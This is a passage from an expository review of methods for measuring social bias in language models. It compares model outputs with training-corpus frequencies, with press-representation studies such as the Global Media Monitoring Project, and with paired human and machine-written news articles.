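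In *Unmasking the Mask*, Kaneko and Bollegala (2021) measured how often words for different social groups appear in 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and books, the usual training text for these models. Words for socially advantaged groups ranked higher on average in all nine categories of bias. For example, "Americans" appeared 116,064 times and "immigrants" 53,054 times. But the comparison used only four common words per group, and in the religion category the average ranks were nearly equal (4.25 and 4.75).

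A model that has learned these frequencies may give "he" a higher probability than "she" in almost any sentence, whether it concerns a CEO or a nurse. To isolate this effect, Kaneko and Bollegala hid every word in every sentence. With no content visible, a score that depended only on stereotypes would be close to 50%. But RoBERTa, a larger relative of BERT, scored the stereotypical version higher in 65% of the pairs about advantaged groups and in only 37% of the pairs about disadvantaged groups. For BERT, the figures were 54% and 47%. Scores that depend on hidden words can therefore exaggerate stereotypes such as "men are CEOs" and understate ones such as "women are too sensitive". Some of the gap may come from word length, since models split rare words into more pieces.

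Kaneko and Bollegala propose showing the model the whole sentence and measuring how well it predicts each word. This reduced the gap between the two kinds of pairs from 28 points to 13 for RoBERTa and from 7 to 4 for BERT. It also lowered BERT's overall bias score from 58.6% under the standard method for CrowS-Pairs to 52.9%. A lower score isn't necessarily more accurate, but the new method's results also matched people's judgments better about which pairs express a bias.

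Neither method measures amplification, because both compare the model with a score of 50% and not with its training text.

### Rare names and countries

A model might also learn less accurate or more stereotyped associations for groups that rarely appear in its training text. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, tested this with 3,757 American first names, each labelled by the most common gender and racial group among people with that name. They counted the names in reconstructions of the training text of four early models. In C4, the median White male name appeared 163,014 times, compared with 16,843 for the median Black female name and 13,149 for the median Hispanic female name.

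In BERT, rarer non-White names were more closely associated with unpleasant words, with a correlation of 0.49 between frequency and pleasantness. This result depended on the word list and the model. The correlation was −0.02 with a shorter list of pleasant and unpleasant words, and between −0.14 and 0.02 in the other three models with the original list. Rarer names also did not always show more bias. Among women's names in BERT, the common ones were more strongly linked with family than with careers. Wolfe and Caliskan also measured these associations by cosine similarity, so some of the correlation may be the same kind of artefact that van Loon and colleagues found in tweets.

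They also put each name into the same 1,000 sentences. In all four models, the internal representations of rare names changed less from one sentence to the next than those of more common names. A model that adjusts less to context might rely more on whatever it associates with the name, though the study didn't test that. Wolfe and Caliskan concluded that the models had overfitted, or learned too much from the few contexts in which they had seen each rare name. This conclusion relied partly on a second measurement, which Wolfe withdrew in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* (2022) after finding a bug in the code.

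The best evidence that frequency itself changes a model's behaviour comes from country names. *Richer Countries and Richer Representations* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) tested how well BERT could fill in country names removed from Wikipedia sentences, using 100 sentences per country. BERT was right 42% of the time for countries that are common in its training text and 26% of the time for rare ones. A country's frequency is closely correlated with its GDP (0.82). Zhou and colleagues then trained BERT further on 1,000 sentences about each of 20 randomly chosen countries. Its accuracy rose by 13% on those countries and fell by 3% on the others.

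The ten countries that BERT predicted most often made up 25% of its answers, though any ten of the 134 countries made up only about 7% of the correct ones. This gap may not be amplification, because the test weighted all countries equally, while some appear more often than others in the training text. When a sentence offers few clues, the more common country is the better guess. A fair test would include each country as often as it appears in the corpus.

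Newer data has the same imbalance. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) found correlations of 0.84 and 0.81 between a country's GDP and how often the country appears in two large collections of English image captions.

Recent studies of names in current models are harder to interpret because researchers could not count the names in the training text. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) asked five small open models which of two first names best fitted a sentence. All five favoured the more popular name, after adjustment for gender, age and race. But the study measured popularity by the number of American babies given the name, and a name can be common among children born in the 2010s and still rare in text. The order of the options mattered more than anything about the names, and the models were between 2.5 and 22 times as likely to pick the first name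 as the second.

In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) tested 12 tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, on nearly half a million names from Florida's voter rolls. Common names were more likely to be single tokens. But even among names of similar frequency and length, the odds of being a single token were 3.4 times as high for male names as for female ones, and less than half as high for Black names as for White ones.

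To test whether tokenization matters, they matched 200 pairs of names on race, gender, length and frequency in the voter rolls. In each pair, three current models represented one name as a single token and the other as two or three. Partway through the models' calculations, the single-token names were on average more strongly linked with words such as "excellent" for a fellowship applicant, but also with "worried" and "ill" for a patient. By the final output, the fellowship gap had shrunk and the gaps for hiring and medical concern had reversed. Tokenization therefore affects how a model processes a name, but it doesn't give single-token names a consistent advantage. A single-token name may also have been more common than its partner in the training text, even though the two were matched on frequency in the voter rolls.

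### Correcting for frequency

The most direct correction is to compare words that are equally common. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues suggest choosing male and female words with similar average frequencies, or duplicating random documents until the two groups are balanced. Pronouns are hard to balance either way, because no female pronoun in Wikipedia is as common as "he", and duplicating the documents that contain "she" also duplicates everything else in them. Names can be matched, but a Hispanic woman's name that is as common in C4 as a typical White man's name is atypical of Hispanic women's names, so results for matched names may not apply to most Hispanic women.

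Shuffling the corpus shows how much bias a method finds where none exists. Researchers can run this check on any embedding or counting method, and should distrust a result that also appears in the shuffled text. Retraining a large language model on shuffled text would be expensive and would produce a useless model, but researchers can instead measure the model's general preference for "he". Kaneko and Bollegala describe an earlier method that does this for masked models. It compares the probability of "he" in a sentence such as "___ is an engineer" with its probability when the occupation is also blank. Like PMI, the ratio of these probabilities shows how much the occupation changes the chance of "he", so researchers can compare it with a ratio from the corpus if the corpus count uses the same kind of sentence.

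Partial correlation removes the part of a relationship that word frequency can explain. The researcher predicts the corpus scores and the model's scores separately from word frequency, then correlates what each prediction leaves unexplained. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to compare a model with its corpus at many points in training. Researchers can also divide the words into groups of similar frequency and repeat the analysis in each. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 12 models tended to associate abstract words with men. The pattern held on average among both the rarest fifth of words and the most common fifth, so frequency can't fully account for it.

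Like any correlation, a partial correlation can't show whether the model's associations are stronger than the corpus's. And if a model treats a group worse because the group's names are rare, controlling for frequency will hide that bias. A better way to test whether word frequency causes a bias is to change the frequency and retrain the model, as EleutherAI did with gendered pronouns in Pythia's training text.

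Smoothing deals with small counts by adding a constant to every count, which also makes it possible to calculate PMI when two words never appear together. The table shows the effect of adding one to the counts for women and for men.

| Passages about women | All gendered passages | Share of women | Share after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 8 | 25% | 30% |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 25% | 25% |

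Smoothing barely affects proportions based on large counts but pulls those based on small counts towards parity. If a researcher smooths only the corpus counts, a model that generates women about 25% of the time will appear to amplify the bias in the second row by 5 points. Making the added constants proportional to the numbers of women and men in the whole corpus pulls rare occupations towards the base rate instead, which is usually a better guess than parity.

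The size of the constant matters even more for ratios. Valentini and colleagues use a constant of 0.01 for PMI. If an occupation appears near eight male words and no female ones, adding 0.01 to both counts makes the ratio of male to female about 800 to 1, while adding 1 makes it 9 to 1. When a conclusion about an occupation depends on the choice of constant, the corpus has too little text about that occupation to support it.

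## Using studies of the press as a baseline

Most developers do not publish their training text, so a researcher who wants a baseline may use press-representation studies, which count or score how groups appear in news coverage. Models learn partly from news, and these studies cover dozens of countries over several decades. But a press study and a count of the training text measure different things, and a model can look more or less skewed than the press depending on which figure the researcher picks.

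### People, quotations and tone

Suppose an article about a hospital strike quotes two male union leaders, mentions a female minister and shows a photograph of a named female nurse. A study that counts everyone in the story records 50% women. A study that counts only people quoted records 0%. A study of tone gives the article a negative score because it contains words such as "strike" and "anger". Studies of film and television use other units, such as speaking characters and minutes on screen.

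The largest count by human readers is the Global Media Monitoring Project, which has recorded one day of news every five years since 1995. WACC, an international organisation that promotes communication rights, coordinates it. In *Who Makes the News?* (2025), Macharia, Dueñas Guzmán and Molina report the results for 6 May 2025, when volunteers in 94 countries coded 30,049 stories from newspapers, radio, television and news websites. For each of the 58,563 people in the stories, the volunteers recorded details such as sex, occupation and role in the story, for example expert or eyewitness.

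The volunteers had to infer gender from what they could see, hear or read. The Global Media Monitoring Project's *England, Northern Ireland, Scotland and Wales National Report* describes this as "an imperfect and subjective exercise". When a person's gender wasn't clear from their name, voice or appearance, the British coders entered "unsure". But they could classify many people whom a list of gendered words would miss, such as a woman identified only by her name or photograph.

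Women were 26% of the people in print and broadcast news and 29% of those on news websites. The online figure is slightly uncertain because another passage of the same report gives 28%, as do the preliminary results in the Global Media Monitoring Project's *Progress on a Plateau* (2025). Women's share was 22% on radio, 26% in newspapers and 28% on television.

Nobody knows how many coding mistakes these figures contain. The usual check is to have two people code the same story and compare their answers, but WACC's *GMMP 2020* describes this as impossible for a study of this size. The 2025 edition did not include the check either. Random mistakes would make the news look more balanced than it is, because there are more men than women to misclassify. If coders recorded the wrong gender for 3% of women and 3% of men, a true share of 26% women would come out as 27.4%.

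### One model, several verdicts

The table uses the distance-from-parity formula to compare several of the project's 2025 figures with a hypothetical model that writes news stories in which 30% of the people are women. A positive number means that the model is further from parity than the press.

| Press figure used as the baseline | Women in the press | Apparent amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, print and broadcast | 19% | −11 |
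| Middle East, print and broadcast | 19% | −11 |
| World, print and broadcast | 26% | −4 |
| World, news websites | 29% | −1 |
| United Kingdom, print and broadcast | 36% | +6 |
| North America, print and broadcast | 40% | +10 |
| United Kingdom, news websites | 42% | +12 |

The same output is 11 points closer to parity than Asian news and 12 points further from it than British news websites. A researcher who chose the baseline after seeing the model's output could report either result.

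The North American figure rests on little data, which makes it a weak baseline even for a model that writes mainly in English. The country tables in Macharia and colleagues' report leave Canada's print and broadcast figures blank. For the United States they list 269 people, 107 of them women. If those people were independent observations, the 95% interval for the share of women would be about 34% to 46%, but it should be wider because people in the same story are not independent. The share also differed sharply between American media, with women making up 46% of the 190 people in newspapers but 24% of the 68 on television.

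The mix of topics matters as much as the country. Women's share of people in print and broadcast news ranged from 15% in sport to 50% in stories about gender-based violence:

| Topic | Share of stories | Women among the people in them |
|---|---|---|
| Politics and government | 26% | 22% |
| Social and legal | 19% | 27% |
| Economy | 17% | 25% |
| Crime and violence | 16% | 21% |
| Science and health | 8% | 36% |
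| Celebrity, arts and media | 6% | 43% |
| Sport | 6% | 15% |
| Gender-based violence | 1.8% | 50% |

A researcher might well ask a model for the same number of stories on each of the eight topics. If the model matched the press within every topic, and each story had the same number of people, women would make up 30% of the people in its stories, the plain average of the last column. The press figure is 26% because politics takes up far more of the news than celebrities do. The model would appear to be 4 points closer to parity than the press, despite matching it on every topic. Weighting the model's results by the share of stories in the middle column brings its overall figure back to about 26%.

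Women's share also varies by role. Women were 23% of the experts in print and broadcast news, but 45% of the people who spoke for popular opinion, as in a street interview. A prompt for "a quote from an expert" therefore needs the lower baseline. Counting people quoted rather than people mentioned made less difference in 2025. Newspapers quoted 53% of the women they covered and 50% of the men, which makes women about 27% of the people quoted, compared with 26% of everyone who appeared.

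Data on occupations are the closest match to the usual tests of language models. In 2025, women were 22% of the engineers and other science and technology professionals in print and broadcast news. This group is too broad to serve as a baseline for engineers alone, and the figure has changed quickly, from 10% in 2015 to 20% in 2020. If women were 10% of the engineers in a model's output, the model would match the news of 2015 but fall 12 points below the news of 2025, and its training corpus probably contains news from both years.

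The project also records how stories describe people, so researchers can test a model's descriptions as well as its headcounts. Print and broadcast stories presented 10% of the women and 5% of the men as victims, and identified 16% of the women but only 5% of the men by family status, such as wife or father. If a model presented 20% of women and 10% of men as victims, the gap would double from 5 to 10 points, but the ratio would stay at two to one. The model would be presenting a larger share of both sexes as victims, which is a different fault from linking victimhood more strongly with women.

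These figures describe news coverage rather than the real world. Women were 25% of the lawyers and judges in print and broadcast news, but Macharia and colleagues cite research from 11 countries in which women made up 47% of lawyers. If 35% of the lawyers in a model's output were women, the output would be more balanced than the news but less balanced than the profession.

Macharia and colleagues also argue that gender inequality is much more acute in the news than in life, because international indices of gender equality leave 65–75% of the variation in news inequality unexplained. That figure does not support the claim, because it describes how loosely the two measures track each other across countries, and they could be loosely correlated whether the news is more unequal than society or less. The comparison of lawyers is better evidence, although it covers different sets of countries.

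### Counting by software

Human coding is slow, which is why the monitoring project covers one day in five years. Software can process every article an outlet publishes. The Gender Gap Tracker, which Asr, Mazraeh and colleagues described in 2021 in a paper of the same name, collects the daily online output of seven English-language Canadian news outlets and measures who appears in it. It works in roughly these steps:

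1. Find the names of people in the article.
2. Group the words that refer to one person, such as "Anna Clarke", "Clarke" and "she".
3. Find the quotations, and link each to its speaker.
4. Assign a gender to each person, mainly from the name.
5. Count the women and men mentioned, and those quoted.

Between October 2018 and September 2020, the outlets quoted men about three times as often as women. The monitoring project's figure for North America is higher, at 40% women, but both could be right because they cover different samples. The Tracker's figure covers people quoted in Canadian online news over two years, while the project's covers everyone who appeared in a small American sample of print and broadcast news on one day. The Tracker's advantage for testing generated text is that a researcher can run the same kind of software on a model's articles.

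Its French-language counterpart, the Radar de Parité, covers six Canadian outlets. The paper of the same name (Soumah, Rao and colleagues, 2023) reports results from 282,512 articles. Much of the work went into the second step, because French pronouns give different clues from English ones. "His office" and "her office" are both *son bureau*, since *son* agrees with the gender of the office, not its owner. A program that treated *son* as a male word would count many women as men.

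Masculine generics are a bigger problem in German than in English because most occupational nouns have masculine and feminine forms. *taz2024full* (Urchs, Thurner and colleagues, 2025) analyses the people mentioned in more than 1.8 million articles that the Berlin newspaper *taz* published between 1980 and 2024. Men outnumbered women throughout, though coverage gradually became more balanced. *Fair Play in the Newsroom* (2025), by the same group, scores each person, or "actor", separately to compare the sentiment around women and men, how often each is the grammatical subject of a verb, and how articles quote them. Such scores can reveal a skew that headcounts miss, as when a newspaper mentions equal numbers of women and men but mostly describes the men as acting and the women as acted upon. The data comes from a single left-leaning newspaper, so it is a weak baseline for German news in general.

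A news outlet tracking its own progress can tolerate errors in the software as long as they stay constant. Errors matter more when comparing the outlet with a model, because the comparison depends on the size of each figure, not just its change over time, and the software may make different errors in news articles and model output.

Two sorts of error matter. In the first, the software gives people the wrong gender. Let *a* be the proportion of women it labels as men and *b* the proportion of men it labels as women. If p is the true share of women:

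observed share = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

With both error rates at 5%, a true share of 26% becomes an observed share of 28.4%. A researcher who has measured *a* and *b* on a hand-checked sample can reverse the calculation:

p = (observed share − b) / (1 − a − b)

In the second sort of error, the software misses people. Suppose it finds 85% of the men quoted in newspapers but only 70% of the women, perhaps because it recognizes fewer of the women's names. If women are really 26% of the people quoted, the software reports 22%. Now suppose a model writes articles that also have 26% women, but gives everyone a common full name and an obvious "she said" or "he said". If the software finds 95% of both groups in those articles, it reports the correct 26%. The model then appears to be 4 points closer to parity than the press, only because the software misses a larger share of women than of men in the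 newspapers.

An overall accuracy rate would hide this problem. In the example, the software finds 81% of all the people quoted in newspapers, which sounds acceptable, but it misses women twice as often as men. A useful evaluation reports errors separately for women and men, and for human and machine text.

### Measuring tone

For some groups, the main concern is how the press writes about them. In *Covering Muslims*, Bleich and van der Veen (2022) measured the tone of US newspaper articles from 1996 to 2016 that mention Muslims or Islam. They scored the articles with software that uses published lists of positive and negative words. Raw scores from such lists have no meaning on their own, so the researchers compared them with the scores of 48,283 articles chosen to represent American newspaper coverage in general. They set the average of that sample to zero and used its standard deviation,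 the typical distance of an article from the average, as the unit.

The average article mentioning Muslims scored −0.94, which was more negative than about 84% of the representative sample. This is close to the 83% expected for that score if the sample followed a normal curve exactly.

Zero on this scale is the tone of an ordinary newspaper article, which may itself be gloomy. The score also measures the tone of the whole article, not its attitude to Muslims. A sympathetic report on an attack at a mosque would score as very negative because it would be full of words such as "killed" and "grief", while an article that politely questioned whether Muslims belong in America might score near zero.

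The fixed scale makes it possible to place a model's articles alongside those from newspapers. A researcher could do so as follows:

1. Have the model write two sets of news articles, one that mentions Muslims and one that covers the news in general. Choose the first set with the same search words that Bleich and van der Veen used.
2. Remove anything a newspaper would not print, such as an offer to revise the draft, and keep the articles to a typical newspaper length. Scores for very short texts vary more, because a single word can change them.
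3. Score every article with the same word lists and the same rules for handling them.
4. Convert each list's score to the newspaper scale with z = (x − μ)/σ. Here x is the article's raw score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the 48,283 newspaper articles on that list.
5. Average the results across the lists, then rescale that average so that the newspaper sample again has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
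6. Compare the average for the first set with −0.94, and compare the gap between the two sets with the same gap in the press.

The general articles matter because a model may write more cheerfully about everything. Suppose a model produced these averages:

| | General articles | Articles mentioning Muslims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 0 | −0.94 | −0.94 |
| Model | +0.60 | −0.50 | −1.10 |

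The model's articles about Muslims are less negative than those in newspapers. In both sources, articles that mention Muslims are more negative than articles that don't, but this gap is 0.16 of a standard deviation larger in the model's articles. Both comparisons are worth reporting, though only the gap measures how strongly Muslims are associated with negative tone.

Step 4 has to use the newspapers' standard deviation. If the model's general articles varied little, with a standard deviation of only 0.5 on the newspaper scale, dividing by that would turn the gap of −1.10 into −2.20. Choi and colleagues' personality scores had the same problem, which used the spread among repeated runs of a model in place of the spread among people.

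The prompts for the first set are the hardest part to design. Many newspaper articles mention Muslims only in passing, in a story about an election or a war. A prompt such as "Write a news article about Muslims" would make them the main subject, which would change the tone for reasons unrelated to what the model learned. One alternative is to generate a large number of general articles and keep those that mention Muslims. Another is to give the model headlines from the original newspapers, as some experiments on machine-written news have done. Each generated article then has a human-written counterpart, but the headline fixes its topic. If a model exaggerates mainly by choosing violent topics whenever Muslims are involved, using headlines would remove the behaviour the researcher wanted to measure.

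### From the press to the training corpus

A model that is more skewed than the press has not necessarily amplified the bias in its training text. News is only part of what a general model is trained on, and developers seldom report how much. Suppose women are 26% of the people in the news, and news supplies a fifth of the relevant passages. Women's share in the whole corpus could be anything from about 5%, if the other passages mentioned no women, to about 85%, if they mentioned only women. If news supplied 90% of the passages, the range would be about 23% to 33%. A press baseline is much more informative for a model trained mainly on news.

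The best argument for a press baseline is that researchers can prompt a model for news. A model learns that a headline and a dateline usually precede news writing, so its articles should depend mostly on the news in its corpus and much less on recipes or fan fiction. Seshadri and colleagues compared prompts with similar captions for the same reason. The press is therefore a far better baseline for "Write a news report about a strike" than for "Tell me a story about an engineer". However, the news in the study may not resemble the news in the corpus.

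The Global Media Monitoring Project's *Media sampling guide* (2025) excludes several kinds of text that web corpora can contain. It restricts newspapers to printed dailies, leaving out weekend papers and news magazines. For online news, it specifies major national sites and excludes blogs, wire services such as Reuters, specialist sites and readers' comments. A wire report that 200 local sites republish may appear 200 times in a corpus unless the developer removes duplicates, but the project's volunteers would see it only in the outlets they monitored.

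Press studies also count people or articles, but a model trains on words. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 short reports of 200 words each, in which women are 30% of the people mentioned, and ten features of 3,000 words each, in which they are 15%. If every article mentions the same number of people, women are 28.6% of the total. But the features contain 30,000 of the 50,000 words, so if references to people are equally frequent throughout, women receive 21% of the references. A researcher who used the published 28.6% as the baseline would find almost 8 percentage points of amplification in a model that had reproduced the text exactly.

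Macharia and colleagues also weight each country's contribution to the global average by its population, its number of media outlets and the reach of each medium, so that the average describes the world's news audiences. That is sensible for their purpose, but an English-language corpus draws on countries in very different proportions. Pooling their unweighted newspaper counts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Ireland and New Zealand gives 1,042 women among 2,918 people, or 36%. If 30% of the people in a model's text were women, the model would be closer to parity than the world's newspapers but further from it than newspapers in these five countries.

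The project also publishes a single score for each country, the GEM-Index, which is even less suitable as a baseline. It averages the gap between women's and men's percentages over six measures, and ranges from −100 (only men) to 100 (only women). The American score of −31.6 means that women averaged 34% across the measures. One of the measures is the share of reporters who are women, which has no equivalent in a generated story without a byline.

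The age of the text can also matter. Women's share of the people in newspapers rose from 16% in 1995 to 26% in 2015 and has stayed there. For newspapers as a whole, it makes little difference whether a corpus dates mostly from 2015 or 2025, but including a large archive from the 1990s would lower the corpus's share of women. The number of participating countries also fell from 116 in 2020 to 94 in 2025, so small changes between editions may reflect which countries took part.

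The events of a single day can distort a count of that day's news. The conclave to elect a new pope was due to begin the day after the 2025 count, and stories about it made up much of the social and legal news. Women's share in that category fell from 32% in 2020 to 27%, and coverage of the cardinals, who are all men, may explain some of the fall. In Britain, women's share on news websites rose from 27% to 42%. The British team notes that photographs from the previous evening's Met Gala, a fashion event in New York, brought many female celebrities into the online sample. A training corpus covers thousands of days, so no single event would change women's share this much.

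Broadcast figures are a poor guide to written text, even when they come from the right country and year. In France, women were 38% of the people in television news but 22% of those in newspapers. Television shows people whom nobody names, and those people don't appear in a transcript. For a text model, a researcher should use only the newspaper and website figures.

A press study's methods may be more useful than its totals. When a model's training corpus is open, a researcher can pick out the corpus's news pages, apply the study's coding rules to a random sample of them, and code the model's news articles in the same way. This replaces the published percentage with one measured in the text the model was trained on. Comparing the two percentages would also show how far off the published one was, which would help researchers who have to rely on published figures because a model's corpus isn't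 available.

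## Machine-written news and stories compared with human ones

Researchers can avoid many of the problems with published press figures by giving a model the headline or summary of a real news story, having it write its own version, and scoring both texts the same way. Results from studies that use this method or a similar one differ on whether machine-written news is more biased than human news. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure bias.

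### What pairing controls

Pairing keeps the mix of topics the same in both sets of texts. If a fifth of the real articles are about sport, so are a fifth of the model's, and the shortage of women in sports news lowers the figure for women in both sets. Pairing also cancels any scoring error that is equally common in both sets.

The headlines determine what the model's stories are about, and the model has less information than the journalist did. Given the headline "Mayor resigns over budget", for example, it has to guess the mayor's gender.

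Suppose every article is about one person, 30% of these people are women, and the headlines never reveal the person's gender. A model that wrote about women 30% of the time would match the journalists overall, but it would get the gender wrong in 42% of the articles (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3). The average signed difference between the paired articles would be zero, while the average absolute difference would be 42 percentage points. A study that reports only absolute differences could therefore find a large bias in a model with no overall skew.

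Like other press baselines, the human articles are not the model's training corpus, so a paired study can't show amplification on its own.

### Seven models and 8,629 headlines

Fang, Che and colleagues (2023), in *Bias of AI-Generated Content*, had seven models write articles from the headlines of 8,629 *New York Times* and Reuters articles. They chose articles from December 2022 to April 2023 so that the models would not have seen them in training. For each original article and its machine-written counterpart, they calculated the female share of all gendered words and took the absolute difference. They did the same for words linked to White, Black and Asian people, using the largest of the three differences. The racial words came from phrases such as "black teacher" and from the names of people whose race the researchers looked up on Wikipedia.

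| Model | Average words per article | Gender: average absolute difference | Race: average absolute difference | Net change in White share | Net change in Black share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | 575 | 24.1 | 37.4 | +20.1 | −11.7 |
| GPT-2 | 373 | 32.0 | 40.3 | +3.6 | −2.0 |
| GPT-3, smaller | 209 | 18.6 | 26.6 | +4.7 | −4.1 |
| GPT-3, larger | 254 | 16.9 | 24.4 | +2.5 | −2.3 |
| ChatGPT | 292 | 15.4 | 23.3 | +2.4 | −1.9 |
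| Cohere | 505 | 19.7 | 26.7 | +2.6 | −2.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 208 | 23.0 | 29.1 | +2.7 | −2.8 |

Articles from all seven models had a higher White share and a lower Black share than the originals, but the net changes were below 5 percentage points for every model except Grover, an early system built to write news. ChatGPT's articles differed from the originals by 23 points on average, but the White share rose by only 2.4 points because most of the differences cancelled out.

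For gender, Fang and colleagues looked at the original articles that contained female words. ChatGPT's version had a lower female share in 57% of these cases, and Grover's in 74%. They describe this as prejudice against women, but it is weak evidence, because selecting articles that mention women makes a fall likely even for a model that matches the journalists overall. In the example of the mayor, such a model would lower the female share in 70% of the articles about women, because it would write about a man in those cases.

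Fang and colleagues also report that the female share fell by an average of 24.5 points in ChatGPT's articles, but they averaged only the articles in which it fell. An average over all pairs that counts both rises and falls, which they give for race, would be a better test.

Article length also affects the scores. The original articles averaged 675 words, more than twice as many as ChatGPT's. A shorter article tends to mention fewer people and is more likely to mention only one gender, which increases the absolute difference. Fang and colleagues also had to drop any pair in which either article had no gendered words. This removed 58% of the pairs for ChatGPT and 67% for LLaMA-7B, so the scores for different models are based on different sets of articles.

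The sentence-level comparison used a sentiment scale from −1 to 1. For gender, the average absolute difference between the generated articles and the originals was between 0.14 and 0.17. But six of the seven models wrote more negatively about women than the originals did in fewer than half of the articles. The same was true of all seven models for Black people. These results give little sign that the models wrote more harshly about either group.

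For whole documents, the researchers used software to sort the text into 250 topics and identify those linked with each group. The average difference in the share of gendered topics was 24 to 29 percentage points, and for race it was 28 to 54 points. The share of female topics was lower than in the original in 26% of ChatGPT's articles and 41% of GPT-2's. Those percentages include articles whose originals had no female topics, where the share could not fall, so they are not comparable with the 57% and 74% for words.

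### Treating journalists as unbiased

Fang and colleagues used human articles as the reference because it makes little sense to expect some stories to mention different groups equally. A report on the men's World Cup, for example, will mostly mention men. The team chose the *New York Times* and Reuters because both rank highly for accurate and unbiased reporting.

That reputation does not show that the two outlets represent women and men fairly. If an original article quotes three men and one woman and the model's version quotes two of each, the model's bias score rises even though its version is balanced. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the human articles contain far fewer female words than male ones. They say their results concern how a model presents a story, since any bias in the choice of stories is the same as in the human articles. On that reading, their scores measure how far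 a model's articles differ from those of two newsrooms, and that difference may or may not be harmful.

### Abortion and immigration on cable news

Nah, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias or Algorithmic Reconstruction?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about GPT-2. They trained it further on CNN and Fox News transcripts, 500 for each combination of network and topic, then prompted it with a single word, "abortion" or "immigration". The machine articles therefore had no direct human counterparts, but the researchers compared them with the transcripts the model had just learned from. This is closer to a test of amplification than Fang and colleagues' comparison.

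Three trained coders looked for bias in the articles.

| Type of bias | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Against women, CNN abortion news | 17% | 19% |
| Against women, Fox abortion news | 14% | 13% |
| Against immigrants, CNN immigration news | 24% | 17% |
| Against immigrants, Fox immigration news | 33% | 23% |

Nah and colleagues report that none of these differences is statistically significant. But their published test statistics are about what 100 articles per group would produce. If the coders read 500 articles per group, as the paper describes, both drops in bias against immigrants would be significant.

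A bigger problem with the comparison is that the texts differ in length. CNN's immigration transcripts averaged 2,561 words and the machine articles 521, so each transcript gave coders about five times as much text in which to find a biased passage. If such passages were scattered at random, a 521-word extract from a transcript would contain one only about 5% of the time, compared with 17% for the machine articles. Biased passages probably cluster in certain transcripts, which would put the rate for extracts somewhere between 5% and 24%. The machine news could therefore be more or less biased than the human news.

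The results for ethnic words were very different. White-related words rose from 38.5% of all ethnic words in CNN's transcripts to 74.6% in the machine versions, and from 36.6% to 68.9% for Fox. Asian-related words fell to little more than 1% in both sets of machine articles. Decoding may be part of the cause, because the model drew each word from only the five most likely candidates, which makes rare words even rarer. The word "White" is also a poor marker of race in political news unless the count leaves out "the White House".

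### Political slant

In *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News*, Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024) gave the models more information by having them write from journalists' own summaries of their articles. They used 2,100 human articles, 300 in each of seven subjects, including politics, religion, guns and sport. Nine models each wrote three versions of every article, one with no political instruction, one as left-wing news and one as right-wing news, for a total of 56,700 articles.

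A classifier estimated the probability that each article was right-wing or left-wing. The political score and the shift are:

PA = P(right) − P(left)

ΔPA = PA(generated) − PA(human)

A negative shift means the model's version is further left than the journalist's. The formula does not require the human article to be neutral, and it keeps the sign of each change.

Most instruction-tuned models shifted left, even without a political instruction. GPT-4 shifted furthest, followed by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2-Chat. Base models stayed much closer to the human articles. When asked for right-wing news, most models produced something near the centre, though Llama 2-Chat leaned right. Gemma Instruct stayed close to neutral whatever the prompt.

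The study includes base and instruction-following versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, which makes post-training a plausible cause of the shift. But the two kinds of model received differently worded prompts, which could account for some of the gap.

Classifying political slant is difficult. One of the two trained classifiers leaned left and the other right, so Trhlik and Stenetorp averaged their results. They then repeated the analysis with five language models as judges and found broadly the same pattern. One judge, GPT-3.5, correctly classified about 59.8% of a separate set of labelled articles. Llama 2-Chat was especially likely to label its own articles right-wing, and pairing machine-written articles with human ones does not remove this error.

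A shift to the left is not necessarily amplification, because it would bring a right-leaning article closer to the centre.

### Why the results conflict

Two of these studies tested GPT-2 for gender and racial bias. Fang and colleagues rated it among the most biased models, while Nah and colleagues found it no more biased than cable news. Nah and colleagues' version had extra training on the cable news transcripts it was compared with, which may explain part of the difference.

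The choice of measure probably explains more, since measures of how often a group is mentioned can conflict with measures of how it is described, even within a single study. In Nah and colleagues' study of immigration news, the share of White-related words was nearly twice as high in machine-written articles as in human ones, but coders found bias against immigrants less often. In Fang and colleagues' study, machine-written articles often had a lower female share of gendered words than human ones, but their sentences about women were usually no more negative.

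Topic also affects the word counts. In CNN's abortion coverage, pronouns mostly referred to politicians such as Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. The machine versions more often referred to "a woman" or "a person", and used more female words relative to male ones than the transcripts did. The same model might well mention fewer women in sports news. Scoring one collection of articles with every method would show how much of the disagreement remains.

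The newest models in these three studies date from early 2024, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The problems with length, selection and absolute differences would affect a study of current models just as much.

### Models as news editors

Paired studies fix the stories in advance, so they can't test which stories a model would cover. Long, McCray and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring the News Judgment of Large Language Models* by asking eight models to act as assignment editors at a local newspaper. In each trial, a model saw 20 fictional missing-persons cases and chose a few for in-depth coverage. The researchers assigned race and gender to the cases at random, so a preference for one group could not come from the facts of its cases.

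When the descriptions stated race, seven of the eight models chose Black people more often than White people. GPT-4o chose Black people about twice as often. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking chose the two groups almost equally often. In trials that also included Latino and Asian people, the models usually chose Black people most often and Asian people least often.

Most of the preference disappeared when the descriptions gave only names associated with each group, although GPT-4o and Mistral Large still slightly favoured Black-sounding names. The strong preference returned when the descriptions gave both names and racial labels.

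This is the reverse of the pattern researchers have documented in the American press, known as "Missing White Woman Syndrome". Long and colleagues give the example of the intense coverage of Gabby Petito, a White woman who disappeared in 2021, and the little coverage of Daniel Robinson, a Black man who disappeared the same year. But like the press, the models chose women and girls more often than men and boys, about 60% of the time.

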